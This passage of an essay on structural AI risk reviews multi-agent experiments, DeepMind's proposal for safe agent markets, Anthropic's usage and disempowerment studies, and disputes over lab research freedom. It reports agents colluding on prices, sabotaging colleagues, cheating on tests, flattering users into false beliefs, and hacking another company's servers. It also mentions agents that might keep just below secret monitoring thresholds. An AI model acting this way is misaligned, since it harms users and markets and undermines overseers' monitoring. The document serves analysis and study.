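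The same pattern appeared when groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four agents shared favored the worse option, but their private facts, taken together, favored the better one. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups using the other models were right only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

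Copies of a model tend to do the same thing in the same situation, so a mistake that would be isolated among people can happen everywhere at once. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a new branch of their code the same name. In another, agents sharing a job queue all tried to get ahead by checking it up to 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

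A small change can sometimes help. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), each agent in a group of nine chose between requesting A, requesting B and waiting. To finish all eight jobs, a group needed at least six requests for A and two for B. In one condition, every agent in a group saw a different random number. These agents requested A almost as often as those in the comparison groups (158 times out of 216, against 160), but the choices within each group were more varied, and nine of the 24 groups finished every job. A developer could add this variety to its own product with little effort, but it has no influence over whether a whole industry ends up relying on two or three models.

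### Markets run by agents

In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents interviewed employees about what they wanted, then bought and sold belongings on their behalf. According to NDTV, the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in a week, without human oversight.

The sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), had better controls. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted with Claude for about five minutes about their taste in reading. Their agents then haggled over the books. Each person also ranked ten books as a check on how well the agent had learned their preferences. When comparing two of these books, the agent picked the one its owner had ranked higher 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic considers that surprisingly good for such a short chat, and attributes the market's failures mostly to the agents' limited information about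 their owners rather than to poor trading.

Anthropic then re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. An agent's model affected how well it negotiated more than its instructions did. This is harmless for secondhand books, but if the same is true of wages, rents or insurance, people who can afford a better model would regularly out-negotiate people who can't, and careful instructions would not make up the difference. A lab can measure that advantage in its own models but can't remove it from a market where other companies also sell agents.

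Microsoft Research's *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market of buyers and sellers, gives a reason to be cautious about results from small markets. Agents did well for their users under ideal conditions but worse as the market grew. In larger markets, they were open to manipulation and favored whoever answered fastest.

The most ambitious technical proposal comes from five researchers at Google DeepMind. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, observe that most safety methods assume a single powerful system. They think that artificial general intelligence, AI able to do any task that people routinely do, might instead appear first in a network of agents, none of which could do everything alone. Nobody would necessarily notice when it did. So they want researchers to make the network safe as well as the agents in it, and they propose four layers of protection:

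- **Market design.** Agents trade in an enclosed market with guarded connections to the outside world. Each has an identity tied to a legal owner and puts down a deposit before risky work, which it loses if it behaves badly. Trading halts automatically when activity looks dangerous, as on a stock exchange.
- **Safe agents.** Each agent has to meet minimum standards before it may enter, including a reliable way to shut it down.
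- **Monitoring.** Overseers look for collusion and for groups of agents that suddenly become much more capable. Some of the warning thresholds stay secret, because agents might otherwise keep just below them.
- **Law.** Governments and insurers decide who is liable and how much risk an owner may take, and countries agree on common standards.

The idea of an enclosed market comes from *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025). Tomašev and colleagues expect that, by default, an economy of agents will emerge without a plan and without a clear boundary to the human economy. The main difficulty for the proposal is therefore that somebody would have to build the market, run it and persuade people to use it. Tomašev and colleagues recognize that safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, so careful agents could lose business to careless ones. They suggest safety certificates that let careful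 agents charge more. They also warn that whoever controls the market's central systems could abuse them.

One of their hopes is that a market of agents may be easier to govern than a single powerful AI, because its transactions are visible while an AI's reasoning is not. Anthropic's pricing experiment suggests that visible transactions may not be enough to identify collusion. Some agents matched prices through public listings, and honest shops also watch what their competitors charge.

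Tomašev and colleagues report no experiments, and say that many of their measures still need development. Later studies have tested only parts of similar schemes, such as the rule against checking out with unread messages. Nobody has shown that the layers would work together or withstand agents trying to get around them. Still, the proposal is a sign of disagreement within Google DeepMind. In the same year that the company's safety plan left structural risks to others, some of its own researchers set out a long list of technical work on them. Three of the proposal's four layers consist mainly of things that engineers would build.

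### From a simulation to a real institution

These experiments are better at showing that a failure can happen than how often it will. The researchers designed most of the situations to cause trouble, with conflicting goals or resources that run out. One model's safety gap was 59 points in one task and 3 in another, so no single figure from such a study describes what agents will do in a hospital or a bank. Anthropic expects agents in the wider world to act less alike than its own did, since they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude.

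In *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, the software blogger Mawer (2026) discusses a Harvard preprint in which 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate get away with it. Mawer put an approved cheat into a software project and ran Anthropic's coding agent on it 200 times. The agent never copied the cheat, but it never removed it either. Mawer thinks cheating spreads through the rules for accepting work, not through the code. This small test of one tool cannot refute the preprint, but it suggests that details of a set-up can decide the result.

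Real institutions also have protections that the simulations left out. A company that fixes prices risks a fine, and a contractor who sabotages colleagues loses work. Anthropic's agents had no reputation to protect and no court to go to. Adding reputations and courts might prevent much of the bad behavior, but it might not if agents act too fast for courts or can start again under a new name.

Some of the failures match events outside the laboratory. Anthropic based its sabotage experiment on behavior it had seen in actual use, and Paliskara and colleagues cite a group of agents that hijacked a public wiki. Simulations are probably most reliable for comparing remedies. If a safety lead helps in three different tasks and peer review helps in none, a company has good reason to try a safety lead first, even if it doesn't know how large the benefit will be.

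### What a developer can fix, measure or only leave to others

For some structural risks, labs are wrong to say that technical work can do little. When agents book a group trip without reading one another's messages, the company that runs the platform can reproduce the failure, add a check, and confirm that it helps. A company can do the same for most harms that arise within its own team of agents. But customers will pay to avoid these harms, so progress on them is weak evidence that labs are concerned about structural risks.

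A lab can measure some other risks but not fix them alone, such as the loss of entry-level jobs. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that junior positions made up a shrinking share of the company's technical hiring. By August 2026, AI agents that worked interactively with staff were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), researchers interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude, who reported few layoffs but less hiring. Those companies are customers, so they don't represent the economy as a whole.

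Anthropic could hire more beginners, and a law firm could keep training its juniors, but a single employer would hardly change the supply of experienced people in its profession. Anthropic could also make Claude worse at beginners' work, but customers would switch to another model. It is up to governments and employers together to pay for training across an industry or change what employers gain from hiring beginners. They would do this better with internal figures such as agent hours per employee.

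Experiments of this kind cannot test some structural risks. One is a fall in the labor share, the part of a country's income that goes to workers as pay instead of to owners as profit. Another is a state that needs its citizens less because it can live on taxes from AI companies. Both are central to Kulveit and colleagues' argument about gradual disempowerment. Testing them properly would take a whole economy, many years, and a second country for comparison. A lab could simulate a government whose income no longer depends on its citizens and see whether it still listens to them. But the result would depend on how the programmers designed the simulation and on what the model had read about politics, so the experiment would build in assumptions about the very question it was meant to answer.

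National accounts and history are better evidence here. Political scientists have long compared states funded by oil with states funded by taxes on people's work, and economists have tracked the labor share for decades. The case for a division of labor is strong for these risks because social scientists have research methods that labs lack.

Even so, a lab could test individual steps of the argument. It could, for example, have simulated companies compete, some with people approving every major decision and some without, to find out how much requiring approval puts them at a disadvantage. It could also find out which decisions people and companies have begun to hand over to AI, although it would need records of how they use its models.

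## What labs learn from watching their models in use

Labs have records of how people use their models, and by 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all employed economists to study what AI does to work. The complaint that labs ignore their effects on society is therefore out of date. But few people do this research, and a lab that measures a problem hasn't necessarily done anything about it.

### Who does the research

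The Anthropic Institute opened in March 2026 with around 30 people from three existing teams, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*. Anthropic says that Societal Impacts studies how people use AI, Economic Research tracks its effects on jobs and the wider economy, and the Frontier Red Team tests the limits of what AI systems can do, including dangerous abilities such as hacking. Since the total includes the Red Team, fewer than 30 people were studying society full-time, although the Red Team also ran the experiments on price-fixing and sabotage among agents.

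Anthropic employs thousands of people, so the Institute probably began with about 1% of its staff. A fairer comparison would be with the number who work on technical safety, but labs rarely publish it. A rough estimate from 80,000 Hours is that 1,000 people worldwide work on alignment and control. The Institute merged three existing teams, so the only new people were a few founding hires, including Matt Botvinick, a former research director at Google DeepMind who leads work on AI and the rule of law, and Anton Korinek, an economist on leave from the University of Virginia.

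In *The “How” and “Why”*, OpenAI's Economic Research team lists among its subjects how AI affects workers and their skills, and how companies reorganize around it. OpenAI also brings in university economists part-time. Through its Economic Research Exchange, it lets some outside researchers use its tools and data for projects with agreed milestones and reviews. This gives them access to resources only a lab has, but OpenAI chooses who gets access and on what terms.

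Google hired Alexander Imas of the University of Chicago in 2026, and Anthropic hired Chad Jones of Stanford as well as Korinek. In *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, Tiku (2026) quotes Molly Kinder, who runs an organization studying AI's impact on workers, as saying there "isn't an endless bench of experts" whom the public trusts on this subject. If labs count on universities to study how AI affects the economy, hiring the professors who study it could weaken that arrangement, depending on how freely they can still publish. All three economists are on leave from their universities and may return.

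Most of these hires are economists, who are well suited to studying jobs and wages. Gradual disempowerment also involves culture and the state, but apart from Botvinick's work on the rule of law, the new positions have little to do with either.

### From conversations to jobs

Anthropic's Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use Claude. According to Anthropic, researchers take a sample of conversations and ask Claude the same set of questions about each one. The questions include what the conversation is for (work, study or personal life) and how much the user leaves to Claude. Claude also assigns each conversation to a work task, which the researchers match to the occupation it usually belongs to.

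Suppose someone asks Claude to translate a contract into French. Anthropic would count this as a translation task, link it to translators, and class it as automation, because the user handed over the whole job. If the user discussed the wording of each clause with Claude, Anthropic would class it as augmentation. Anthropic uses many such conversations to calculate the share of each occupation's tasks that people already do with Claude, which it calls observed exposure. In a sample from late 2025, it found more than 3,000 different work tasks, though the ten most common made up 24% of the conversations.

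In its June report, Anthropic (2026) found that how much people hand over to AI depends heavily on the product. When people wrote a blog post, the median conversation in Claude's chat products had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session in Claude Code, a tool built for longer independent work, had a single human prompt. Claude's freedom to make decisions, rated from 1 to 5, averaged 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, and about two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more of the same kinds of task. A gap remained when both products used the same model. This may be because people who like to delegate prefer Claude Code. But if the product's design encourages delegation, a lab has some control over how much people hand over.

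The same report links usage to a survey of about 9,700 Claude users. One in ten thought they were likely or very likely to lose their own job within a year, but more than a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing theirs above 60%. The people who delegated most were the most optimistic about their own pay and prospects.

These respondents were far from typical. About 30% worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% were women. Anthropic also left out anyone with fewer than five sessions in the few weeks it studied, so someone who had lost their job and their employer's Claude account with it would probably not have been in the sample.

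The index can show which tasks people do with AI, but not whose jobs change as a result. For example, managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. Managers were presumably using Claude to write, program or analyze data, which Anthropic's method links to writers, programmers and analysts.

*AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) describes a case where this would matter, from Anthropic's interviews with business customers. One company decided it could do without junior analysts because executives could now query its databases with AI. In the index, the executives' queries would look like analysts using Claude more.

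### Can usage data give early warning?

Anthropic (2026) says it wants to understand AI's economic effects early enough for policymakers to prepare. OpenAI has a similar aim. For its AI Jobs Transition Framework, it assessed more than 900 occupations by what AI could do in them, how much they need a human, and how demand for the work might change, then compared the results with ChatGPT usage. An economist quoted by Morningstar in a discussion of this research called the jobs at highest risk, such as data entry and customer service, the "clearest candidates for early-warning monitoring".

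Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research team for a time and left the company in May 2026, doubts that usage data can predict job losses. While there, she pushed the company to share data on how people use ChatGPT. But when policymakers approached her at a summit in India in February, she had to explain that a worker's conversations with ChatGPT provide only partial information. She told Tiku that they don't show whether an outsourced worker is about to lose the job to an AI agent.

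A call center worker in Manila might use a chatbot to draft replies for a client in Chicago, and her conversations would look like augmentation. The client's executives could then decide in a meeting to switch to an agent, possibly from a different AI company. The chatbot's records wouldn't change until her conversations stopped.

Labs also have records of what businesses build with their models. Brookings, a think tank, noted that about half of Claude chatbot use was augmentation, whereas 77% of the tasks that businesses ran by connecting their own software to Claude were automation. It argued that the biggest risk to jobs may come from companies that redesign whole workflows. Business records are closer to what Mishkin wants to know, but they still show tasks rather than effects on jobs. An agent that answers 10,000 customer emails may have replaced forty people, or it may be answering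 emails that the company used to ignore.

Asking employers avoids some of these problems. Neely reports that in Anthropic's interviews at 58 companies, two-thirds said they were hiring less because of AI, but only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. One company cut the number of document reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90% after it began using an agent to check documents. Faisal (2026), in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, adds that contractors, especially those overseas, felt the effects first. These are the kind of workers Mishkin had in mind, and American unemployment figures wouldn't include the overseas contractors either.

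Usage data are more useful in combination with official statistics. TechInformed describes a working paper in which two Anthropic economists, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, used observed exposure to identify the occupations where AI should matter most. They found no systematic rise in unemployment in those occupations since the release of ChatGPT, but tentative evidence of slower hiring of people aged 22 to 25. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) reports that economists at the Federal Reserve also found small and mixed effects on the labor market.

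According to Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026), OpenAI describes the categories in its framework as a map of where pressure on jobs may appear first and says they "are not job loss forecasts." This is compatible with Mishkin's objection. A government could use such a map to choose which occupations to survey every month, but it would still need the survey to learn what employers were planning.

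Past data also can't show how fast things will change. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in May 2025 that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that McCrory, the company's head of economics, had found no material rise so far. Both could turn out to be right, because the period Amodei gave runs until May 2030.

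For the longer term, Anthropic's economists use an economic model instead. In the fastest-growth scenarios of their *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, knowledge workers' wages and job prospects suffer, but society is far richer, and the challenge is to share the gains. In their argument about gradual disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues doubt that a state would keep sharing wealth with citizens whose work it no longer needed.

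### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* looks for signs of disempowerment in the conversations. Two of its four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, co-wrote the original paper on gradual disempowerment and supervised this project. The other two, Mrinank Sharma, who led the study, and Miles McCain, worked at Anthropic.

Sharma and co-authors call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Transcripts seldom show what a person truly values, so the study mostly measured whether a conversation was the kind that could lead to one of these outcomes.

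The sample was 1.5 million conversations from the consumer version of Claude between December 12 and 19, 2025. A smaller model filtered out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest. In a check, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of the human rating on a four-level scale. That is a lenient standard, so the rates are approximate. The table gives them as Anthropic reported them in its own summary.

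| What the conversation could distort | Example of a severe case | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | A user trusts only Claude's ethical guidance | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | A user leaves many decisions, in many parts of life, to Claude | 1 in 50 | 1 in 110 | 1 in 6,000 |

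Severe cases were rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 that could severely distort someone's beliefs. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

Some users had apparently already come to harm. In about one conversation in 2,000, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, for example by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. In about one in 5,500, the user had done something that didn't fit their values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote, and later told Claude "it wasn't me". The true numbers are probably higher, since many people who regret following a chatbot's advice won't go back and tell it.

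Claude rarely pushed people in these conversations. Most users asked what to do, or whether they were right, and accepted the answer. Users also gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to others. Ratings fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, but users who had acted on false beliefs remained satisfied.

The study also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over that year. The rise may reflect changes in Claude, in who leaves ratings, or in how willing those people are to discuss personal troubles, and the data can't separate these explanations.

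### What the study leaves out of gradual disempowerment

Under the definition in *Who's in Charge?*, a translator who loses her job to AI, understands exactly why, and protests is not disempowered, because her beliefs are accurate and her actions fit her values. In the account by Kulveit and colleagues, she has lost the economic leverage that gave her influence. *Who's in Charge?* acknowledges that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without the effects it measures, and it leaves to later research the forms of disempowerment in which AI narrows people's options.

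The study's sample contains only consumer conversations, and a filter removed purely technical ones. Much of the work that companies hand over to AI goes through business products or consists of technical tasks, so the study mostly excludes the uses of Claude in which AI replaces people. This was sensible for a study of personal autonomy, but low rates of disempowerment in these conversations are no evidence of low rates in the economy.

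Rating conversations one at a time also misses effects on a whole population. If ten million people each ask Claude the same moral question and get a balanced answer that helps them think, every conversation could get the lowest risk rating, but their opinions might still grow more alike than if they had asked their friends. A lab could look for this with a different kind of study that compares answers and reactions across many users.

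The study measures how often consumers might take on judgments that aren't theirs, which is the first step in the possible link between effects on individuals and effects on the economy. It has no data on whether teams of people and AI that work this way outcompete others.

### From a finding to a different product

Many of these conversations don't count as structural risks under Google DeepMind's test, because Anthropic could prevent the harm by training Claude to respond differently. But if users prefer a chatbot that confirms their suspicions, as the approval ratings suggest, a company that trains its model to question those suspicions may lose users to one that doesn't.

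In the study, Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that scores answers by how likely people are to prefer them. Labs often use such models to train chatbots. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt Claude into disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used a preference model to pick the best. The model was trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, but picking by its scores did not change the share of disempowering answers much. Ordinary training of this kind would therefore probably not solve the problem. The researchers suggest training on people's long-term interests as well as their immediate satisfaction, and having the assistant check in with users from time to time.

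Anthropic admits in its summary that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time. It proposes studying users over longer periods and teaching people to notice when they are giving up their own judgment. It also says that flattery, the most common way Claude distorted beliefs, has declined from one generation of models to the next, but it describes its work on flattery as separate and ongoing. Neither the paper nor the summary names any change to a model, product or release date that resulted from the study, though Anthropic may have made one later or without announcing it.

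The study has been more immediately useful to other researchers because its prompts and rating scales are public. Another lab could use them to run the same analysis on its own chatbot and compare the rates. Universities could use them too, if a lab shared conversations to analyze.

Anthropic does intend its social research to affect its models. It hired Zoë Hitzig, who had studied AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI, to connect its economics work to model training. The June finding about delegation would be an obvious place to start, since Anthropic designs both the chat products and Claude Code. The report discusses what the difference means for measuring AI's impact, but not whether Claude Code should leave more decisions to its users. Customers choose a tool like this because it saves them effort, and a version that kept asking them to decide would annoy many of them.

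## Whether lab researchers can publish unwelcome findings

A lab that leaves structural risks to governments and universities still has to tell them what it learns, including findings that make the lab look bad. This is part of the fifth test, which is whether labs supply what only they have.

Most of the direct evidence comes from people who resigned or lost their jobs. They know more about commercial pressure than outsiders do, but they are not a representative sample. Researchers whose unwelcome papers passed the company's review have no story to tell reporters, and neither do those who never proposed such a paper because a manager would have disliked it. The accounts of people who left can therefore show what form the pressure takes, but not how common it is.

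### OpenAI's economists

In December 2025, Wired reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on economic harms, such as the jobs AI might replace, and preferred to publicize good news. The report's central claim is that at least two members of the economic research team had quit over this. Briefly's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* attributes that claim to four of Wired's sources, without naming them.

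One of the two was Tom Cunningham, an economist who left in September 2025 and joined METR. In a farewell message to colleagues, he described a tension between doing serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). Other outlets made the charge sound stronger. Briefly's summary said the team was acting as a "propaganda arm", which is not the phrase eWeek quotes.

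Soon after Cunningham left, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, sent staff a memo saying that the company should "build solutions" as well as publish research on hard subjects. Kwon denied wanting to avoid those subjects. He argued that because OpenAI puts AI into the world, people expect it to take responsibility for the results, not just study them. A spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, told Wired that OpenAI had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, in 2024, and that this research covered disruption as well as benefits.

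Neither eWeek nor Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* identifies a study OpenAI blocked or a result it changed. Without an example, outsiders can't tell whether managers suppressed findings, asked for more evidence, or chose other projects.

Kwon's position is reasonable for a harm that OpenAI can fix. If researchers find that a chatbot makes lonely people more isolated, the company should change the chatbot. But a lab can't retrain a country's workforce or rewrite its tax laws. If managers prefer research that comes with a solution, they will tend to pass over problems that only governments can solve, which are the ones governments most need to hear about. Kwon didn't say that a solution had to come first, so the seriousness of this problem depends on how managers applied the memo.

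Gizmodo also cites Wired's report that Chatterji answers to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, whom it describes as an expert in damage control. This makes an executive who deals with the company's political problems responsible for research that could cause such problems, though it doesn't prove interference.

OpenAI has published work on job losses since then. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), which the company filed under "Global Affairs", introduced its framework for judging which occupations AI puts at risk. In *The “How” and “Why”*, the economists list layoffs and the distribution of economic power among their subjects. So OpenAI doesn't forbid the topic, but it's harder to judge whether the company softens particular results. The occupation report came out four months after Wired's story, so the criticism may have encouraged OpenAI to publish it.

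### Why Miles Brundage left

Miles Brundage led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence. He left OpenAI in October 2024 after more than six years. News reports about Cunningham cite Brundage as an earlier case of the same problem, usually with one sentence about how hard it had become to publish.

Brundage gave several reasons for leaving in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, and limits on publishing were only one of them. He wrote that so many people reviewed what OpenAI published that he struggled to publish on all the topics he cared about. He thought it reasonable for a company to have some limits, and had helped write OpenAI's own rules, but the constraints had "become too much" for him. He also wanted to be less biased and to avoid the suspicion, which he thought justified, that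 people feel toward policy ideas from industry. And he had already told OpenAI's executives and board much of what he thought they needed to do. He found it hard to say which reason mattered most, and he didn't name a paper that the company had stopped.

Much of this supports a division of labor. Brundage thought outsiders do some research better, more often in policy than in safety and security. When a company that sells AI warns that AI is advancing quickly, people often dismiss the warning as hype. He would lose some inside information by leaving, but he believed public information was enough to justify urgency.

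Brundage also reported that OpenAI had offered his next project money, free use of its models and early access to new ones, and that OpenAI would have no right to review his work before publication. A lab that gave outside researchers such terms would meet much of the fifth test. Brundage had not decided whether to accept, because the support could make him less independent or make him appear less independent.

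When he left, OpenAI split up the AGI Readiness team. The team's economists, led by Pamela Mishkin, moved under Chatterji, and the other members joined various teams. Fortune (2024) saw this as another sign that OpenAI was moving away from safety, and reported that about half of the company's safety-focused staff had left in the months before August 2024. The economists kept working, and OpenAI said their research grew. But OpenAI no longer had a team dedicated to AGI readiness, and the economists now worked under the arrangement that Cunningham later complained about.

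Brundage doubted that a company's incentives would be enough to deal with "ambiguous, novel, diffuse" risks, which describes most structural risks fairly well. He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, and neither was the world. On that view, moving the work outside the labs helps only if somebody builds up the institutions meant to do it.

### What staff may tell outsiders

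Besides publishing papers, lab researchers share knowledge by talking to outside evaluators, officials and colleagues at other companies. OpenAI has had serious disputes over such contacts.

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company had brought in METR to investigate an incident in July, when a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that, according to Korbak, the company said it fired him because of the way he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to preserve people's ability to monitor AI systems. In a public letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said that Balesni had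 removed sensitive details before sharing material. They feared that the company's statements about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. But it did not say what the information was or who had received it, so outsiders cannot judge which side is right. Companies do have legitimate secrets, including security weaknesses that an attacker could use.

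The main harm the letter describes could happen even if OpenAI is right. An employee who sees three colleagues lose their jobs, and doesn't know exactly what they did wrong, has good reason to tell an evaluator less. A company that wants its staff to keep talking to outsiders has to make clear what staff may say.

Balesni's work is the part of this case most relevant to structural risk. If a model that people can't monitor turned out to be faster or cheaper, a lab that insisted on monitoring would fall behind its rivals. Labs can only avoid that by making joint commitments, which require their researchers to talk to one another.

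Anthropic has had public dissent too. In September 2026 one of its researchers, Jacob Coxon, resigned and wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI cared more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed. Racing between developers is the structural risk that the Anthropic Institute's research agenda leaves out. Coxon's complaint was about the company's priorities, not censorship of research, and the two replies suggest Anthropic's staff have some freedom to criticize it. But a social media post can't replace a study of how competition has affected the company's decisions, which only people with access to its records could write.

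### When professors join or hope to join

A company can influence research before anyone writes a paper. In Tiku's July 2026 Washington Post article on the hiring of economists, Brad Carson, a former university president, draws a comparison with Exxon, where a newly hired researcher would not be free to publish just anything on climate change. Carson said that former academics had sent him policy papers that their new tech employers would not let them publish.

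This is the most specific claim of suppression in any of these cases, because it concerns finished papers. But Carson would not name the companies, so they may not include any frontier lab, and he did not say how many papers there were or why the employers objected. He chairs a political fundraising group that Anthropic and employees of leading AI companies support, so he has no obvious wish to harm the whole industry, but he isn't neutral. He said the companies are "not in the business of truth-telling" and did not blame them, but he considered the unpublished papers a loss to society.

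Stephen Casper, a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School, said that the prospect of a job at an AI lab can narrow what academics study and recommend, even if they have never worked for one. Speaking from his former office at MIT, he said that most people on that floor had some idea of one day working for Anthropic. Someone who hopes for an offer may, without being told to, avoid a study that would embarrass the company. Casper had publicly promised never to work for a big tech company, but he would still accept money from AI labs through a third party because federal funding for science had become uncertain. His account is one person's impression of his colleagues. A survey could test it by asking researchers which projects they had dropped and why.

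The companies' answers in Tiku's article don't address either charge directly. Google said that society needs more data so decision-makers can respond to what is happening. Jack Clark, who heads the Anthropic Institute, had said in May that the company's research gives the world better data, including when the results reflect badly on AI. Chatterji had written that his team publishes quickly so policymakers can act in time. These are good reasons to publish, but they don't explain who can stop a paper or on what grounds.

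Mishkin, who had left OpenAI by then, made a different criticism of the labs' choice of topics. She said they sometimes focus on a future in which AI automates every job, and pay less attention to other effects, such as worse working conditions or employers using AI as permission to reorganize their staff. This could happen without any censorship, because total automation is an impressive subject for a company that builds AI, while a call center's use of AI to make its remaining workers go faster may reflect badly on a paying customer.

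### Unwelcome findings that labs did publish

Labs have published findings they might have preferred not to publicize. Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic's junior technical hiring had declined, and that even its non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their AI agents produced. The second finding is awkward for a company that relies on people to oversee its models. Anthropic also reported how often Claude's conversations could distort people's beliefs and values, and that users rated many of those conversations highly.

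Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, has also been blunt in public. At a Harvard event in September 2026, he said that AI would probably increase inequality between workers and owners. According to a Chinese account of the event, *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”* (Zhao, 2026), workers now receive about 60 cents of each dollar of income, and in an extreme scenario their share would fall by about 15 percentage points. McCrory also said that people did not notice when a stronger model got better terms from a weaker one. He discussed a tax on tokens to discourage excessive automation, and compared it to taxes on carbon and tobacco. Anthropic sells tokens, so its own customers would pay such a tax.

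The Verge's *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything* describes Anthropic's nine-person societal impacts team, which has no direct equivalent at the other big AI companies. Deep Ganguli, who leads the team, wants to find and share "inconvenient truths" that companies have reasons not to publicize. On its page, Anthropic's *Societal impacts*, the team promises to publish what it learns and to support outside researchers. The promise is voluntary, and the company could change it.

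These examples disprove the strongest version of the charge, that labs publish only good news about their effects on society. They don't show what labs hold back, since nobody outside the labs has a list of the studies their researchers began. The complaints about economic research also mostly concern OpenAI, while most of the unwelcome findings come from Anthropic.

Some of the findings are also less unwelcome than they seem. News that Claude can do the work of a junior programmer worries junior programmers, but it also gives their employers a reason to buy Claude. The result about negotiation could alarm a regulator and persuade customers to pay for the stronger model. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulations that suit it, as eWeek recounts. A better test is whether researchers can publish findings that would cost the company money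 if people acted on them. The case for a token tax meets that test. So does the finding that users approve of distorting conversations, because a chatbot that disagrees with people more often might lose some of them.

McCrory's team is also studying whether Anthropic could steer AI toward helping workers instead of replacing them. The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026) reports that the work is part of a wider effort to weigh harm to the public from the company's decisions against its commercial interests. McCrory did not know whether such steering was possible. If the team finds that a profitable product does more harm than good, Anthropic's decision to publish or withhold that result will reveal more about its openness than a forecast for the whole economy does.

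### How tobacco and drug companies influenced research

Older industries, unlike the AI cases, have a large number of studies to compare. *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (Fabbri, Lai and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 36 studies of how companies affect the choice of research topics, mostly in health-related fields. Nineteen compared the topics of research with different sponsors and showed that companies tend to favor work on products and activities that can be sold. Seven used internal company documents to show how industries moved whole fields toward topics that helped them in court or in politics. In the other ten, which used surveys and interviews, researchers were generally aware that a sponsor could affect their priorities.

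Three tobacco companies, for example, founded the Center for Indoor Air Research in 1988, as evidence grew that secondhand smoke causes disease. The center paid for studies of other indoor air pollutants. Such a study could be sound and still help the companies, because it suggested that smoke was one problem among many.

Money was also associated with what researchers concluded. *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews. Of the 31 by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful. Only 10 of the other 75 did.

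Fabbri and colleagues describe a mechanism close to what Casper and Mishkin say about AI, but the tobacco comparison goes too far in other ways. By the 1980s, scientists already knew that smoking kills, and the companies paid people to cast doubt on it. Economists still honestly disagree about what AI will do to jobs. Tobacco companies also often worked through academics who seemed independent, whereas readers can see that a report on Anthropic's website comes from Anthropic and take that into account. It is harder for them to do so when the author is a well-known professor on leave from a university. And even where sponsors and research topics are linked, the money may not have changed anyone's mind, because companies may choose researchers who already share their interests.

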